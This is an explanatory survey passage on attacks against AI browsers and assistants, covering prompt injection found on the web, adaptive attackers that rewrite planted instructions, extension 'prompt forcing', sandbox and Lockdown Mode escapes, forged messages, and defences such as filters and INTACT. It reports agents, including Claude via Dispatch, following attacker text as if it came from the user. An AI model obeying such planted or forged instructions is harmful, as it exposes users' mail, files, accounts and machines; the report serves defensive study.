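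Research systems provide better measurements of automated attacks. In *MUZZLE* (2026), an attacking program watches an agent do a task, ranks the places on the page where planted text might influence the agent, and rewrites the text after each failure. It found 44 different attacks on four web applications, including three that crossed from one application to another. The agents ran in a closed test environment and weren't consumer products. Wang and colleagues also found that rewriting helped against SeeAct, an older open-source agent, raising the success rate for airline data on a Reddit page from 42% to 84%. Comet and Atlas were tested only with handwritten attacks, because automated ones would have taken too much manual work, so their leak rates might well have been higher against a patient attacker.

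### The price of a safer assistant

In the Washington study, the products that could do the least had the strongest security. Firefox's assistant had none of the kinds of access tested in the study's table, so it can't fill in a form or compare two tabs. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could do most of what a person can do in a browser, and an attacker who took control of either could do the same.

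An assistant's powers limit how much damage an attack can do, while its refusals determine how often the attack works. Claude for Chrome had greater powers than Atlas but refused the simple instruction that Atlas followed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner still warn users against Claude for Chrome in particular. Their warning is reasonable if refusals are less dependable than limits on powers, as the BioShocking result suggests. But it is based on what could happen, since the study's only theft of data was from Atlas.

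The researchers think users won't always have to choose between a useful assistant and a safe one. They note that browser makers had to rebuild simple features, such as searching for a word on a page with frames, when they began running each site in a separate process. For AI browsers, the researchers suggest a separate assistant for each origin, records of where every piece of text came from, and certain actions that only a real user can take. SOPGuard is an attempt to keep such records. The paper recommends that people avoid AI browsers until such designs are ready, while the project's website, updated in April 2026, asks them only to "proceed with caution".

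### Results that go out of date

AI browsers can change while researchers are testing them. In the Washington study's early experiments, Gemini couldn't type into web pages. Google then released a feature called Auto Browse in late January, and the researchers changed Gemini's entry in their table to "yes". Atlas in ordinary mode sometimes read frames in the early experiments but never did in the final ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas release notes* list a new build on 11 February 2026, just after the tests ended.

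Brave's row in the table is out of date as well. The researchers tested the stable version of Leo, which could only read and answer, so the "no" under typing doesn't apply to people who have since switched on Brave's agent.

Atlas, the only browser attacked successfully in all three of these comparisons of consumer browsers, no longer exists. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that it would close on 9 August, less than a year after its launch. In *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, OpenAI now asks administrators to help former Atlas users move to another browser. Nobody can now repeat the attacks on Atlas or check whether OpenAI's fix for BioShocking worked.

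Atlas's abilities have moved to other products. The ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser that can log in to accounts and download files, and OpenAI also runs a browser on its own servers for agents to use. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* also directs people to a ChatGPT extension for Chrome. A browser on OpenAI's servers might keep the assistant away from logins on the user's own machine, while an extension could have the broad access that worried the Washington researchers in Claude for Chrome. The Atlas results don't show whether either is true, because they depended on which pages and logins Atlas gave its model.

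## Analyses of the ordinary code around the model

Most of an AI browser is conventional software, including the code that displays the assistant's replies and controls which other programs can send it commands. A mistake in that code can give an attacker the assistant's powers even if the model never reads any hostile text. In 2018, a similar flaw in Grammarly's extension could expose at most a user's account and documents, but a flaw in an assistant that can open files and send email could expose far more.

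In September 2026 Gal Weizman of the security company Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks on five products: Chrome with its Gemini Live assistant, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon, and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension. In each one, a browser extension took over the assistant or the browser functions behind it.

### The page that gives the orders

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains the design that all five products share. The assistant's "body" is a browser component that can see the screen, open files, use the camera and take actions. Its "brain" runs on the vendor's servers and decides what the body should do. The body accepts commands only from a single web page owned by the vendor, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome or perplexity.ai for Comet. The same-origin policy stops other websites from tampering with that page.

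Browser extensions are a deliberate exception to the same-origin policy. An ad blocker, for example, works by altering other people's pages. Extensions shouldn't be able to control the browser itself, but these browsers let Weizman's extension insert his own code into the vendor's page. His commands passed the body's check because they came from the right page, and the body had no way to check who had written the code there.

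The extension needed two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change the browser's network traffic. Ad blockers use permissions like these, so few users would find the request suspicious. Forever Security lists what the extension could do in each product:

| Product | Reads files on the computer | Turns on camera and microphone | Controls the agent | Takes browser profile data | Takes browsing history | Takes screenshots |
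|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edge | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Opera Neon | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude in Chrome | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The researchers considered Comet the worst case because Perplexity had built the whole browser around its agent and given it broad powers. The "no" for controlling Chrome's agent may only reflect timing, since Google fixed the flaw in early January 2026, a few weeks before it released Auto Browse. According to Forever Security's list, none of the attacks needed a click once the extension was installed, although The Hacker News also says access took a single click.

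A malicious extension is dangerous even without an AI assistant, since it can read private pages and act in the user's logged-in sessions. If it already has permission for every website, controlling the agent lets it do little more. Reading files and switching on the camera are more serious, because those powers belong to the browser rather than to extensions. An extension with permission only for the vendor's site might also gain a lot, because the agent could visit other sites on its behalf.

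Weizman described the Chrome attack in March under the name GlicJack, and the other four attacks use the same idea. Microsoft fixed Edge in July. The Chrome and Edge flaws have CVEs, while the evidence for the other three is Forever Security's own account, supported by the bounties it says the vendors paid.

### Instructions in the user's place

Forever Security calls its way of controlling the agent "prompt forcing". In *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, Trent (2026) distinguishes it from prompt injection because the extension supplies the agent's complete instructions. In one demonstration, the agent summarised a user's emails and sent the summary to the attacker.

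In prompt forcing, the attacker's text is passed to the model as the user's request. Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would follow it, so the vendor has to stop the false request before it reaches the model.

### From the browser to the operating system

In November, Weizman published an attack that reached beyond the browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that can read files and run commands on the user's computer. A feature called Dispatch lets people send the agent tasks from their phones. Weizman reports in *ThisBash Escape* that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai. The website didn't show a link to the feature, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). An extension that could run scripts on claude.ai could therefore send tasks to the desktop agent as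 if the user had typed them.

The test used four manually written prompts to get Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar, but went ahead after a reassuring follow-up message written as if by the user. Claude also asked for approval before acting, but the approval buttons were on the web page the extension controlled, so the extension clicked them. The package then opened the Calculator app, a standard, harmless way to show that an attacker can run programs on a computer. A real attacker could have stolen files or installed a back door, within the limits of Claude's permissions.

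This approval request failed because the attacker could answer it, whereas Notion's failed because it came too late. The extension could not have reached a confirmation window in the desktop app, outside the web page.

The attack works only if the user is logged in to both claude.ai and Claude Desktop, has turned on Dispatch, and has left the computer awake with the app open. An attacker could use a malicious extension, or a legitimate one that has received a compromised update or has a security flaw.

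Weizman warns that an extension on a home computer could use Dispatch to run code on a work laptop if the same personal Claude account is logged in on both. Forever Security has seen personal accounts on its customers' work computers with Dispatch connected across devices, so this could be a real problem for employers. But the test used only one computer, so it did not demonstrate an attack from one computer to another.

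He blames a design that treats a logged-in web session as proof that the user authorised a command on their own machine. The criticism is fair, because anything that can run code on the page can use the session. Anthropic told him in October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month, but he wrote on 4 November that the flaw was still exploitable. He also says that two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, allow the same attack, but his article doesn't include a test of either.

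### A shared conversation that takes over an account

Attackers can exploit some flaws in the surrounding code without an extension. In February 2026 ChatGPT gained a preview that displays HTML from a conversation as a working web page. The HTML may come from a stranger and contain scripts, so ChatGPT runs the preview in a sandbox. Scripts in the sandbox can't read ChatGPT's cookies or stored data, and they need the user's consent to contact outside addresses.

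In late October, Parameter Labs published a way to escape this sandbox, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). The attacker creates a conversation containing a malicious preview, makes the conversation public with ChatGPT's normal sharing feature, and sends someone the link. The victim opens the link and clicks the preview once, though some previews open automatically. The attacker's script then escapes the sandbox, bypasses the site's content security policy, and runs as part of chatgpt.com in the victim's logged-in session.

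The result is much the same as in cross-site scripting. The script can send requests to ChatGPT as the victim, which Parameter Labs says is enough to take over the account. The victim's assistant doesn't have to read or answer anything. The script also isn't limited to data the assistant has retrieved, unlike the image attack on Superhuman Mail, which could steal only retrieved emails.

### What Lockdown Mode is for

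The security company Check Point found a different flaw in the same preview. The flaw defeated Lockdown Mode, a setting OpenAI built for people especially worried about data theft.

OpenAI offered Lockdown Mode to organisations in February (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026) and extended it to personal accounts in June. In the announcement, OpenAI gives executives and security teams at prominent organisations as examples of the intended users, and says most people don't need the setting. Willison (2026), however, concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users against a determined attempt to steal data.

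Lockdown Mode limits the ways ChatGPT can send data out, the last of Willison's three conditions. It doesn't stop hostile instructions from reaching the model. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, browsing is limited to saved copies of pages, and ChatGPT may not display images in its ordinary replies. Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads are off. Users can't give network access to code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing panel. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so a model that follows an attacker's instructions still can't use the blocked features.

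Brinsa (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* that HTML previews weren't among the restricted features. A preview is a web page, which can send data to other addresses, so only the preview's sandbox could keep it from sending the conversation to the attacker's server.

The sandbox's settings allowed a page to open pop-up windows that could run outside the sandbox. ChatGPT relied on a separate script to ask the user before a window opened, but Check Point found a way to open one without triggering that script. Neither the sandbox's restrictions nor Lockdown Mode's applied to a window opened this way.

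In a web browser, the victim had to click inside the preview before the pop-up opened, but in ChatGPT Classic, a desktop app, it opened without a click. Check Point built a malicious custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share, that sent the conversation to the researchers' server while the victim chatted with it. The pop-up in the desktop app kept ChatGPT's icon, so an attacker could also use it to show a convincing fake update.

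According to Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September by removing both pop-up permissions from the sandbox. This was a better repair than improving the script that asked for consent, because the browser itself now blocks the pop-ups, whichever function the page uses to request them. Check Point confirmed that its attack no longer worked and published it on 5 November.

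The fix closed one path for leaking data, but Lockdown Mode still restricts a list of features, so OpenAI has to check every new feature against it. In the desktop app, OpenAI could instead block all outside requests except those it has approved. That would be harder on the website, because the user's browser controls what a separate window can load. OpenAI doesn't promise complete protection and warns on its help page that data could still leak through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities". Earlier in the year, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* had described another way data could leak unnoticed, from the environment where ChatGPT runs code.

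### Forged messages inside the browser

In *Site Isolation is Dead*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Lee, Keum and their university colleagues looked for one kind of mistake in two open-source AI browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions. They found extensions by searching the Chrome Web Store for "AI agent" and reading about projects popular with developers. The most widely used was Sider, with 6 million users.

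Modern browsers run each website in a separate process, a protection called site isolation. If a malicious page exploits a memory error and takes control of its own process, it still can't read the user's webmail, which runs in a different process. To do that, the attacker normally needs a second flaw to escape the browser's sandbox, and such flaws are much harder to find.

AI browsers and extensions are designed to keep this separation. The user types a request into a panel, which sends it to a trusted background process that communicates with the model. A small script in each web page reads the page or clicks its buttons for the assistant. The script has to exchange messages with the background process, but it runs in the same process as the untrusted page.

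Lee and colleagues found that the background process didn't check who had sent a message. A page that had taken control of its own process could send a message in the panel's format, and the background process would pass it to the model as the user's request. The assistant could then open other websites and act there with the user's logins, so the attacker didn't need a sandbox escape.

The forged requests worked against eight of the nine products. The exception was WebPilot, which could only read and summarise certain pages, so an attacker had nothing useful to request. In BrowserOS and two of the extensions, Nanobrowser and Eko, the attacker could open addresses, click buttons and type text on other sites.

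A second attack stole stored data from all nine products. Seven, including WebPilot, exposed the key to the user's account with a model provider, which an attacker could use at the user's expense. Five exposed chat histories, and three exposed the user's name, email address or both. HARPA AI kept its data in storage that web pages couldn't reach directly, but it also answered messages requesting that data, so the precaution didn't protect it.

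The team demonstrated two complete attacks. In one, BrowserOS opened a test copy of a conference submission site, read the victim's unpublished paper, and sent its abstract to the attacker. In the other, the attacker took a chat history from Nanobrowser, then had the assistant use it to write a convincing phishing email and send it from the victim's Gmail account.

All the tests used an old version of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, with known memory errors. An attacker today would need a new error or a victim who hadn't updated. Lee and colleagues count an average of at least one suitable Chrome flaw every two months between 2023 and 2025. That is often enough to worry about, but exploiting one takes much more skill than writing a hostile Reddit comment.

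### How this evidence compares with injection tests

The team also tried indirect prompt injection. Planted instructions to open an address worked in 89% of attempts on BrowserOS and 52% on Nanobrowser, but instructions to take several actions in a row failed. That failure applies only to the team's wording and these two products, since Brave's Reddit comment had led Comet through a long series of steps. A forged request avoids this difficulty because the model treats it as the user's own task.

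The result is the same every time, as with Grammarly's old flaw, so a vendor can quickly confirm that messages can be forged and that the repair works. The Dispatch attack is a partial exception, because it worked only if Claude installed the package, and Claude might have refused in another run.

The repairs can take only a few lines of code. The browser's main process labels each message with the origin of the page that sent it, and a compromised page can't change the label. The background process can compare that label with the panel's address and reject any message that doesn't match. This stops forged requests, whatever they contain, without making the assistant less useful.

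Defending against injection took the team more work. They kept web page content away from the part of BrowserOS that plans the task, and had a second model check each action. Successful injections fell from 89% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks that BrowserOS completed fell from 20% to 14%. Chance could explain that drop, since the test had only 100 tasks. Injections might still succeed if the planted text were adapted to the new defence, since the team had adapted it only to the products' original defences.

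A later change can undo a repair in ordinary code. BrowserOS fixed the flaws that Lee and colleagues reported, then replaced the background process with a small server on the user's computer. The new server also accepted requests without checking who had sent them. The team confirmed that a similar attack was still possible, and it no longer needed a memory error because an ordinary web page could send the forged request.

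Many of these attacks are harder to start than an injection. Anyone can email a hostile instruction to a stranger, but BragJack and the Dispatch attack first need a suitable extension in the victim's browser. Forever Security reports no real attacks using either, and Check Point describes none using its preview flaw. The shared-link takeover was the easiest to start, because the victim only had to open a genuine ChatGPT link and click at most once.

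## Real attacks, and whether repairs last

Researchers attacked Comet, Superhuman Mail and Copilot using their own accounts. In 2026 several teams also searched for instructions that other people had planted for AI systems. They found thousands on the public web, but most were pranks, advertising or attempts to keep AI systems away from a site, and very few were meant to steal data.

### Hidden instructions on the public web

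For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their program looked for 3,963 typical phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. The team then reviewed the matches, because many came from articles and tutorials about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387.

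Only 13 of these were requests for data, and nine of those were only for the AI system's standing instructions. More than half were meant to make the system fail or produce nonsense, such as random numbers. About 4,100 were instructions not to reuse the site's content, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by getting any AI that filled in a form to include a certain word. Some had more than one purpose.

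Site owners planted about 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl, and only 220 came from visitors' comments and similar posts. Common Crawl contains little social media, so it is a poor place to look for copies of the attack on Comet, which used a Reddit comment.

The team also tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models, asking each model to summarise a page containing each one, in four page formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received only the page's plain text, which removes the clues that an instruction was hidden.

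Google also searched Common Crawl and published its results in April 2026. Its staff found candidates by their wording, had Gemini judge their intent, and checked the results by hand. A few aimed to steal data and some would have deleted the user's files, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks. Google saw little use of the exfiltration methods that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the counts.

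Security companies have found clearer cases of fraud. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes 12 cases from data collected by its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. One page contained instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Another sold "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to make an automated ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad reviewer in real use.

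Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks. It reports that 9.5% of the attacks it saw tried to get past content moderation, but it gives no total, so the figure could be 2 attacks out of 21 or 200 out of 2,100. It also rates severity by what the attacker wanted, so an order to delete a database counts as critical even if no AI system would have followed it.

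According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler found two more campaigns. One was a payment scam disguised as software documentation, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first pushed their sites up the search rankings so AI agents would be more likely to find them.

Ordinary businesses also use the technique. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a user clicks one, the instructions are meant to make their assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Stan Ventures reports that Microsoft found them by reviewing 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic. The companies clearly wanted to influence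 real users, but the figure doesn't show how many assistants followed the prompts. It also leaves out instructions hidden in the text of an email, as in the attack on Superhuman Mail.

### What a browser agent encounters

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) could include pages that a public crawler can't reach, because it drew on pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The team, from Perplexity and two universities, used a classifier and a list of phrases to pick out about 1.09 million suspicious pages. Three models then judged each page twice, and the team kept the 58,036 pages that received at least four of the six votes. That is 5.3% of the suspicious pages, which doesn't measure how common such instructions are on the web as a whole.

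After removing private information and discarding pages that failed their checks, the researchers had 32,187 real examples, including 651 from email. They added 6,488 examples from an earlier Perplexity benchmark, BrowseSafe. In the combined collection, 6,887 examples aimed at exfiltration. At least 399 of those must be real examples, because only 6,488 came from BrowseSafe.

That is far more than the 13 that Khodayari and colleagues found, probably in part because people use browser agents on email, shared documents and other pages that a crawler doesn't see. Some of the examples may be security researchers' tests, since one of the attack types is named after an academic benchmark, InjecAgent. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the agent followed any of the instructions when it first read them.

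### Why a victim might not know

The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. In the hypothetical attack on Anna's mailbox, she sees an ordinary summary, perhaps with a broken image. Her bank balance appears in the attacker's server log and in her own browser's network log, which few people open. If someone uses the information against her weeks later, she has no reason to connect it with the summary. An attacker can also delete a web page that contains malicious instructions, or show those instructions only to AI agents.

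If victims trace and report one theft in every 1,000, there is still a 61% chance that nobody has reported any after 500 thefts (0.999^500). The real share is unknown and probably depends on the harm. An unwanted purchase or an emptied mailbox is much easier to notice than a copied email, so a lack of reports is stronger evidence that those more visible attacks are rare.

Google's staff looked for known exfiltration methods and found few, which is better evidence than a lack of reported attacks. The result suggests that mass theft through public web pages was still rare in early 2026, but it provides little evidence about targeted attacks by email.

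### Four meanings of "fixed"

A vendor that announces a fix for a prompt injection flaw may have made any of these repairs:

| Repair | How it works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reported text | Code rejects content that contains certain words | The same request in other words |
| Train or filter against a type of attack | The model learns to refuse such text, or a second model looks for it | Wording that neither model recognises |
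| Close a way out | Code blocks the image, link or form that carried the data | Another way out, or an attack that doesn't need one |
| Reduce the assistant's powers | Code denies the assistant certain logins, tools or sites | A new feature or a user's permission that restores them |

Blocking certain words can stop careless attackers. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, so a short list of phrases would catch nearly all of them. But the team found those instructions by searching for known phrases, so the collection leaves out attackers who avoid those phrases. Unit 42 saw attackers put invisible characters between letters, use lookalike letters from other alphabets, and split one sentence across several parts of a page. Each of these can get past a search for exact words.

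Perplexity's BrowseSafe-Guard is meant to recognise a whole type of attack. Chen and colleagues trained this small model on pairs of pages that were identical except for an instruction planted in one of them, which made it harder for the model to rely on differences in topic or style. The model splits a page into short, overlapping pieces and scores the page by the most suspicious piece, so burying the instruction in a long article doesn't help an attacker. The browser can then send the agent a notice that the page was blocked.

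In a test with one of Google's smaller models as the agent, the filter blocked 94.53% of pages with the original instructions. It also blocked 6.93% of harmless pages, and the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 97.85% to 91.21%. These figures may overstate how well the filter works, because the training and test pages came from the same collection. The earlier BrowseSafe detector missed many of the hostile pages that Wang and colleagues tried.

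A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. Across 15 models, Chen and colleagues found 11,035 cases in which a model followed a planted instruction while doing a task. In 74% of them, the same model had identified the page as an attack when asked only to classify it. Vendors therefore can't assume that a model is safe as an agent because it scores well as a detector.

### When the attacker can try again

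A vendor's retest often repeats the text in the original report, but an attacker can change that text. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that a defence that resists a fixed set of attacks may fail against someone who adapts to it. Chen and colleagues, who cite that paper, measured the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks on 1,024 tasks.

In each test, an agent first encountered an instruction from the BrowseSafe++ collection in a closed environment. If the attack failed, one model analyzed the failure and another rewrote the instruction. This repeated until the attack succeeded or 64 attempts had been made. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded. The last column covers only attacks that had to change something, such as the agent's files or messages.

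| Model used as the agent | Original text | Up to 64 attempts | Up to 64 attempts, attacks that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.37% | 84.18% | 66.67% |

GPT-5.5 appeared safer than Sonnet 5 in tests with only the original texts, but after the texts were rewritten, attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded more than twice as often. The results come from Perplexity's test environment, not from browsers made by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may have other defences. The team didn't run the rewritten attacks against newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

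The BrowseSafe-Guard filter slowed the attacker. After eight attempts, attacks had succeeded on 60% of tasks with the filter and 79% without it. By 64 attempts, the gap had shrunk to about nine percentage points. Nearly all the successful attacks used wording that the filter accepted.

A real attacker can't see an attack fail on a stranger's assistant, but can often install the same product and practise on their own account. The victim may also notice nothing wrong. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something despite the filter, the agent still completed the user's task.

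### A filter that stops 99% of attempts

Willison considers even a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" in security, because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent. If an attacker sends the same email to 100 people who use the same filter, the filter will probably treat every copy the same way. In the extreme case, it has a 99% chance of stopping all 100 copies and a 1% chance of stopping none. The chance of at least one success is then 1%, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent, but the average number of successes is still one, because an email that gets through reaches all 100 people.

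An attacker who learns from each failure usually raises the success rate. The original attack texts succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of tasks. At that rate, 64 independent attempts would succeed on about 27% of tasks, but the rewritten attacks succeeded on 65%. The rewritten attacks had a higher success rate than estimated for independent attempts on six of the seven models tested.

Sonnet 5 was the exception. If each attempt had independently succeeded at its starting rate of 2.05%, attacks would have succeeded on about 73% of tasks, but the rewritten attacks succeeded on only 31%. Apparently, on many tasks where one wording failed, the others failed too. Better training can therefore make an attacker's later attempts less useful, although 31% is still far too high for an assistant with access to someone's mailbox.

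### Limits that don't depend on the wording

Blocking a route that data could leave by works even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. If an email client refuses to load outside images, rewording the prompt won't make it load one. But the attacker can look for another route, as researchers did with Copilot and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode.

Reducing the assistant's powers can prevent both theft and damage. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint says a browser AI "that can only summarize is low-risk". This is true only if the summary can't send anything out, and summaries in Superhuman Mail could.

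In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) argues that filters make attacks less likely to succeed but don't eliminate any type of attack. He recommends specialised agents with limits enforced by ordinary code over an agent that can do anything on any site. He founded a company that makes a browser agent, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but the rewritten attacks on BrowseSafe-Guard support his point about filters.

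Limits on what an agent can access may not last. Brave's separate browser profile keeps the agent away from the user's email only until the user logs in there. Comet's incomplete fixes show why a vendor should test again after changing the product. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that engineers can't solve prompt injection once and then stop working on it.

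### Permissions for each part of a page

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, October 2026) proposed a way to limit an agent's powers without having to identify hostile text. The proposed system, INTACT, uses information that browsers already have about each element of a page, such as a paragraph, link or button. A link can open an address and a form can send data, but a paragraph can do neither. Current AI browsers lose this distinction when they turn the page into plain text or a picture, so text in a paragraph can cause the model to press a button elsewhere.

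INTACT shows the model one element at a time, along with a log of the steps it has already chosen. Suppose a hidden paragraph tells the assistant to press "Pay". The model reads that paragraph separately from the other elements and can propose a step only for it. Ordinary code rejects the step, because the assistant can't press a paragraph. When the model later processes the "Pay" button, its input doesn't include the paragraph's text.

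INTACT also records which script created or changed each page element. If an advertiser's script writes a notice into a shop's page, the browser normally treats the notice as the shop's own. On 1,270 real pages, this standard method wrongly attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site. INTACT labels third-party elements correctly and prompts the user before the assistant acts on one.

Iqbal planted attacks in 1,091 real pages. A conventional planner let through 73.1% of them, and INTACT's let through 12.8%. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most lead to a request for the user's consent, so the outcome would depend on how carefully people read such requests. Showing elements separately disrupted 3.7% of tasks and slowed the agent, though Iqbal expects that handling several elements at once would remove most of the delay.

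INTACT assumes that the website itself is honest, and it covers attacks within one page. It therefore doesn't cover Trail of Bits' attacks on Comet, which used pages that the attacker owned. The Reddit attack is a harder case because Reddit's own server delivers its users' comments. INTACT would apparently treat a hostile comment as Reddit's content and not ask the user about it. The comment's text still couldn't make the assistant press a button elsewhere on the page, but the assistant would be allowed to open a link inside the comment.

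## How different vendors answered the same kind of report

Vendors can respond very differently to the same flaw. In four cases, researchers found one kind of weakness in several AI browsers and told each vendor. These cases are the University of Washington study of the same-origin policy, LayerX's BioShocking game, Forever Security's BragJack extension, and Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, a set of attacks that the security company presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026.

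The comparison is rough because a weakness that exposes private mail in one browser may do little harm in another. A dash in the table means that the researchers mention none.

| Finding | Vendor | Answer | Repair | Payment | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington study | Brave, Google, Microsoft | Thoughtful replies | – | – | – |
| Washington study | OpenAI | Declined | – | – | – |
| Washington study | Perplexity | No reply at first, then apparently declined | – | – | – |
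| Washington study | Anthropic, Mozilla | No reply | – | – | – |
| BioShocking | OpenAI | Accepted | Fixed | – | – |
| BioShocking | Anthropic | Attempted a repair | Failed, according to LayerX | – | – |
| BioShocking | Perplexity | "Closed / ignored" | – | – | – |
| BioShocking | Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | No reply | – | – | – |
| BragJack | Google | Paid a bounty | Fixed in January 2026 | $7,000 | Yes, scored 8.8 |
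| BragJack | Perplexity | Paid a bounty | Unconfirmed | $7,000 | None |
| BragJack | Microsoft | Paid a bounty | Fixed in July 2026 | $5,000 | Yes, scored 4.2 |
| BragJack | Opera | Paid a bounty | Unconfirmed | $900 | None |
| BragJack | Anthropic | Paid a bounty | Unconfirmed | $600 | None |
| PleaseFix | Anthropic | Classed as "informative" | None by August 2026 | – | – |
| PleaseFix | OpenAI | Acknowledged | None by August 2026 | – | – |
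| PleaseFix | Perplexity | Acted on the report | Blocked local files, but Zenity got past the block twice | – | – |
| PleaseFix | Google, Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear | – | – |

### Seven vendors and one study

Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their findings to all seven vendors when they submitted their paper, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, more than 60 days before it came out. Three published accounts of the replies disagree about Perplexity and Firefox, Mozilla's browser. The paper reports that Brave, Google and Microsoft replied thoughtfully, OpenAI declined, and Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox had not yet replied. The paper's website, last updated on 15 April 2026, lists Firefox both among the vendors that declined and among those that hadn't replied, and gives no answer for Perplexity. A University of Washington news article, written after the researchers presented the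 paper on 26 April, reports that Perplexity and OpenAI declined and that Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond.

The simplest explanation is that Perplexity declined after the researchers had finished the paper, and that one mention of "Firefox" on the website should read "Perplexity". OpenAI's reason for declining, the lack of an end-to-end attack, is well documented, but Perplexity's is less certain because it appears only in the sentence with the apparent mistake.

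It was easy for Brave and Microsoft to reply politely, because the tested versions of Brave's assistant and Microsoft's Copilot couldn't type into pages and so couldn't have carried out the study's main attack. Microsoft had also helped fund the research through gifts. Google's reply is more significant, because Chrome with Gemini could both read other sites' frames and fill in forms. Mozilla's silence matters less than Anthropic's, because Firefox's assistant had almost nothing to repair, while Claude's extension was the product the researchers particularly warned users about.

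### Eight months with BioShocking

LayerX gave most vendors much longer. It reported the BioShocking attack to Perplexity on 20 October 2025, to OpenAI and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma on 30 October, and to Anthropic on 26 January 2026. LayerX's page has no date, but Mascellino's (2026) article on the attack, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, appeared on 24 June. Most vendors therefore had about eight months before the article appeared, and Anthropic had about five.

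LayerX's page doesn't quote any vendor, and its entry for Anthropic is "Patch failed", with no explanation of what Anthropic changed or how LayerX tested it. The original attack may still have worked, or LayerX may have needed a new version, which would be a quite different failure. Perplexity's entry is "Closed / ignored", which leaves unclear whether Perplexity made a decision about the report, perhaps that it duplicated an earlier one, or made no decision about it.

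Perplexity's first response to a report hasn't always predicted its later actions. When LayerX reported CometJacking, an earlier attack that hid instructions for Comet in a link, Perplexity initially saw no security impact, according to aicentral in *Open Sesame*. After a separate disclosure in November 2025, Perplexity silently disabled a Comet interface that gave access to the user's computer without explicit permission. Vendors that fix flaws without announcing it may seem less responsive than they are, and their users can't tell whether they are still at risk.

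### What the same attack was worth

BragJack allows the closest comparison because Forever Security used the same idea against five products and listed what it could do in each. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) gives the payments, which total $20,500.

In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude's extension, the attacker could control the agent but do nothing else on Forever Security's list. Microsoft paid $5,000, Opera $900 and Anthropic $600 for what looks like the same result. The agents may differ in ways the list doesn't show, and each company sets its own prices. But a researcher who wants to be paid for finding such flaws has a clear reason to look in Edge first.

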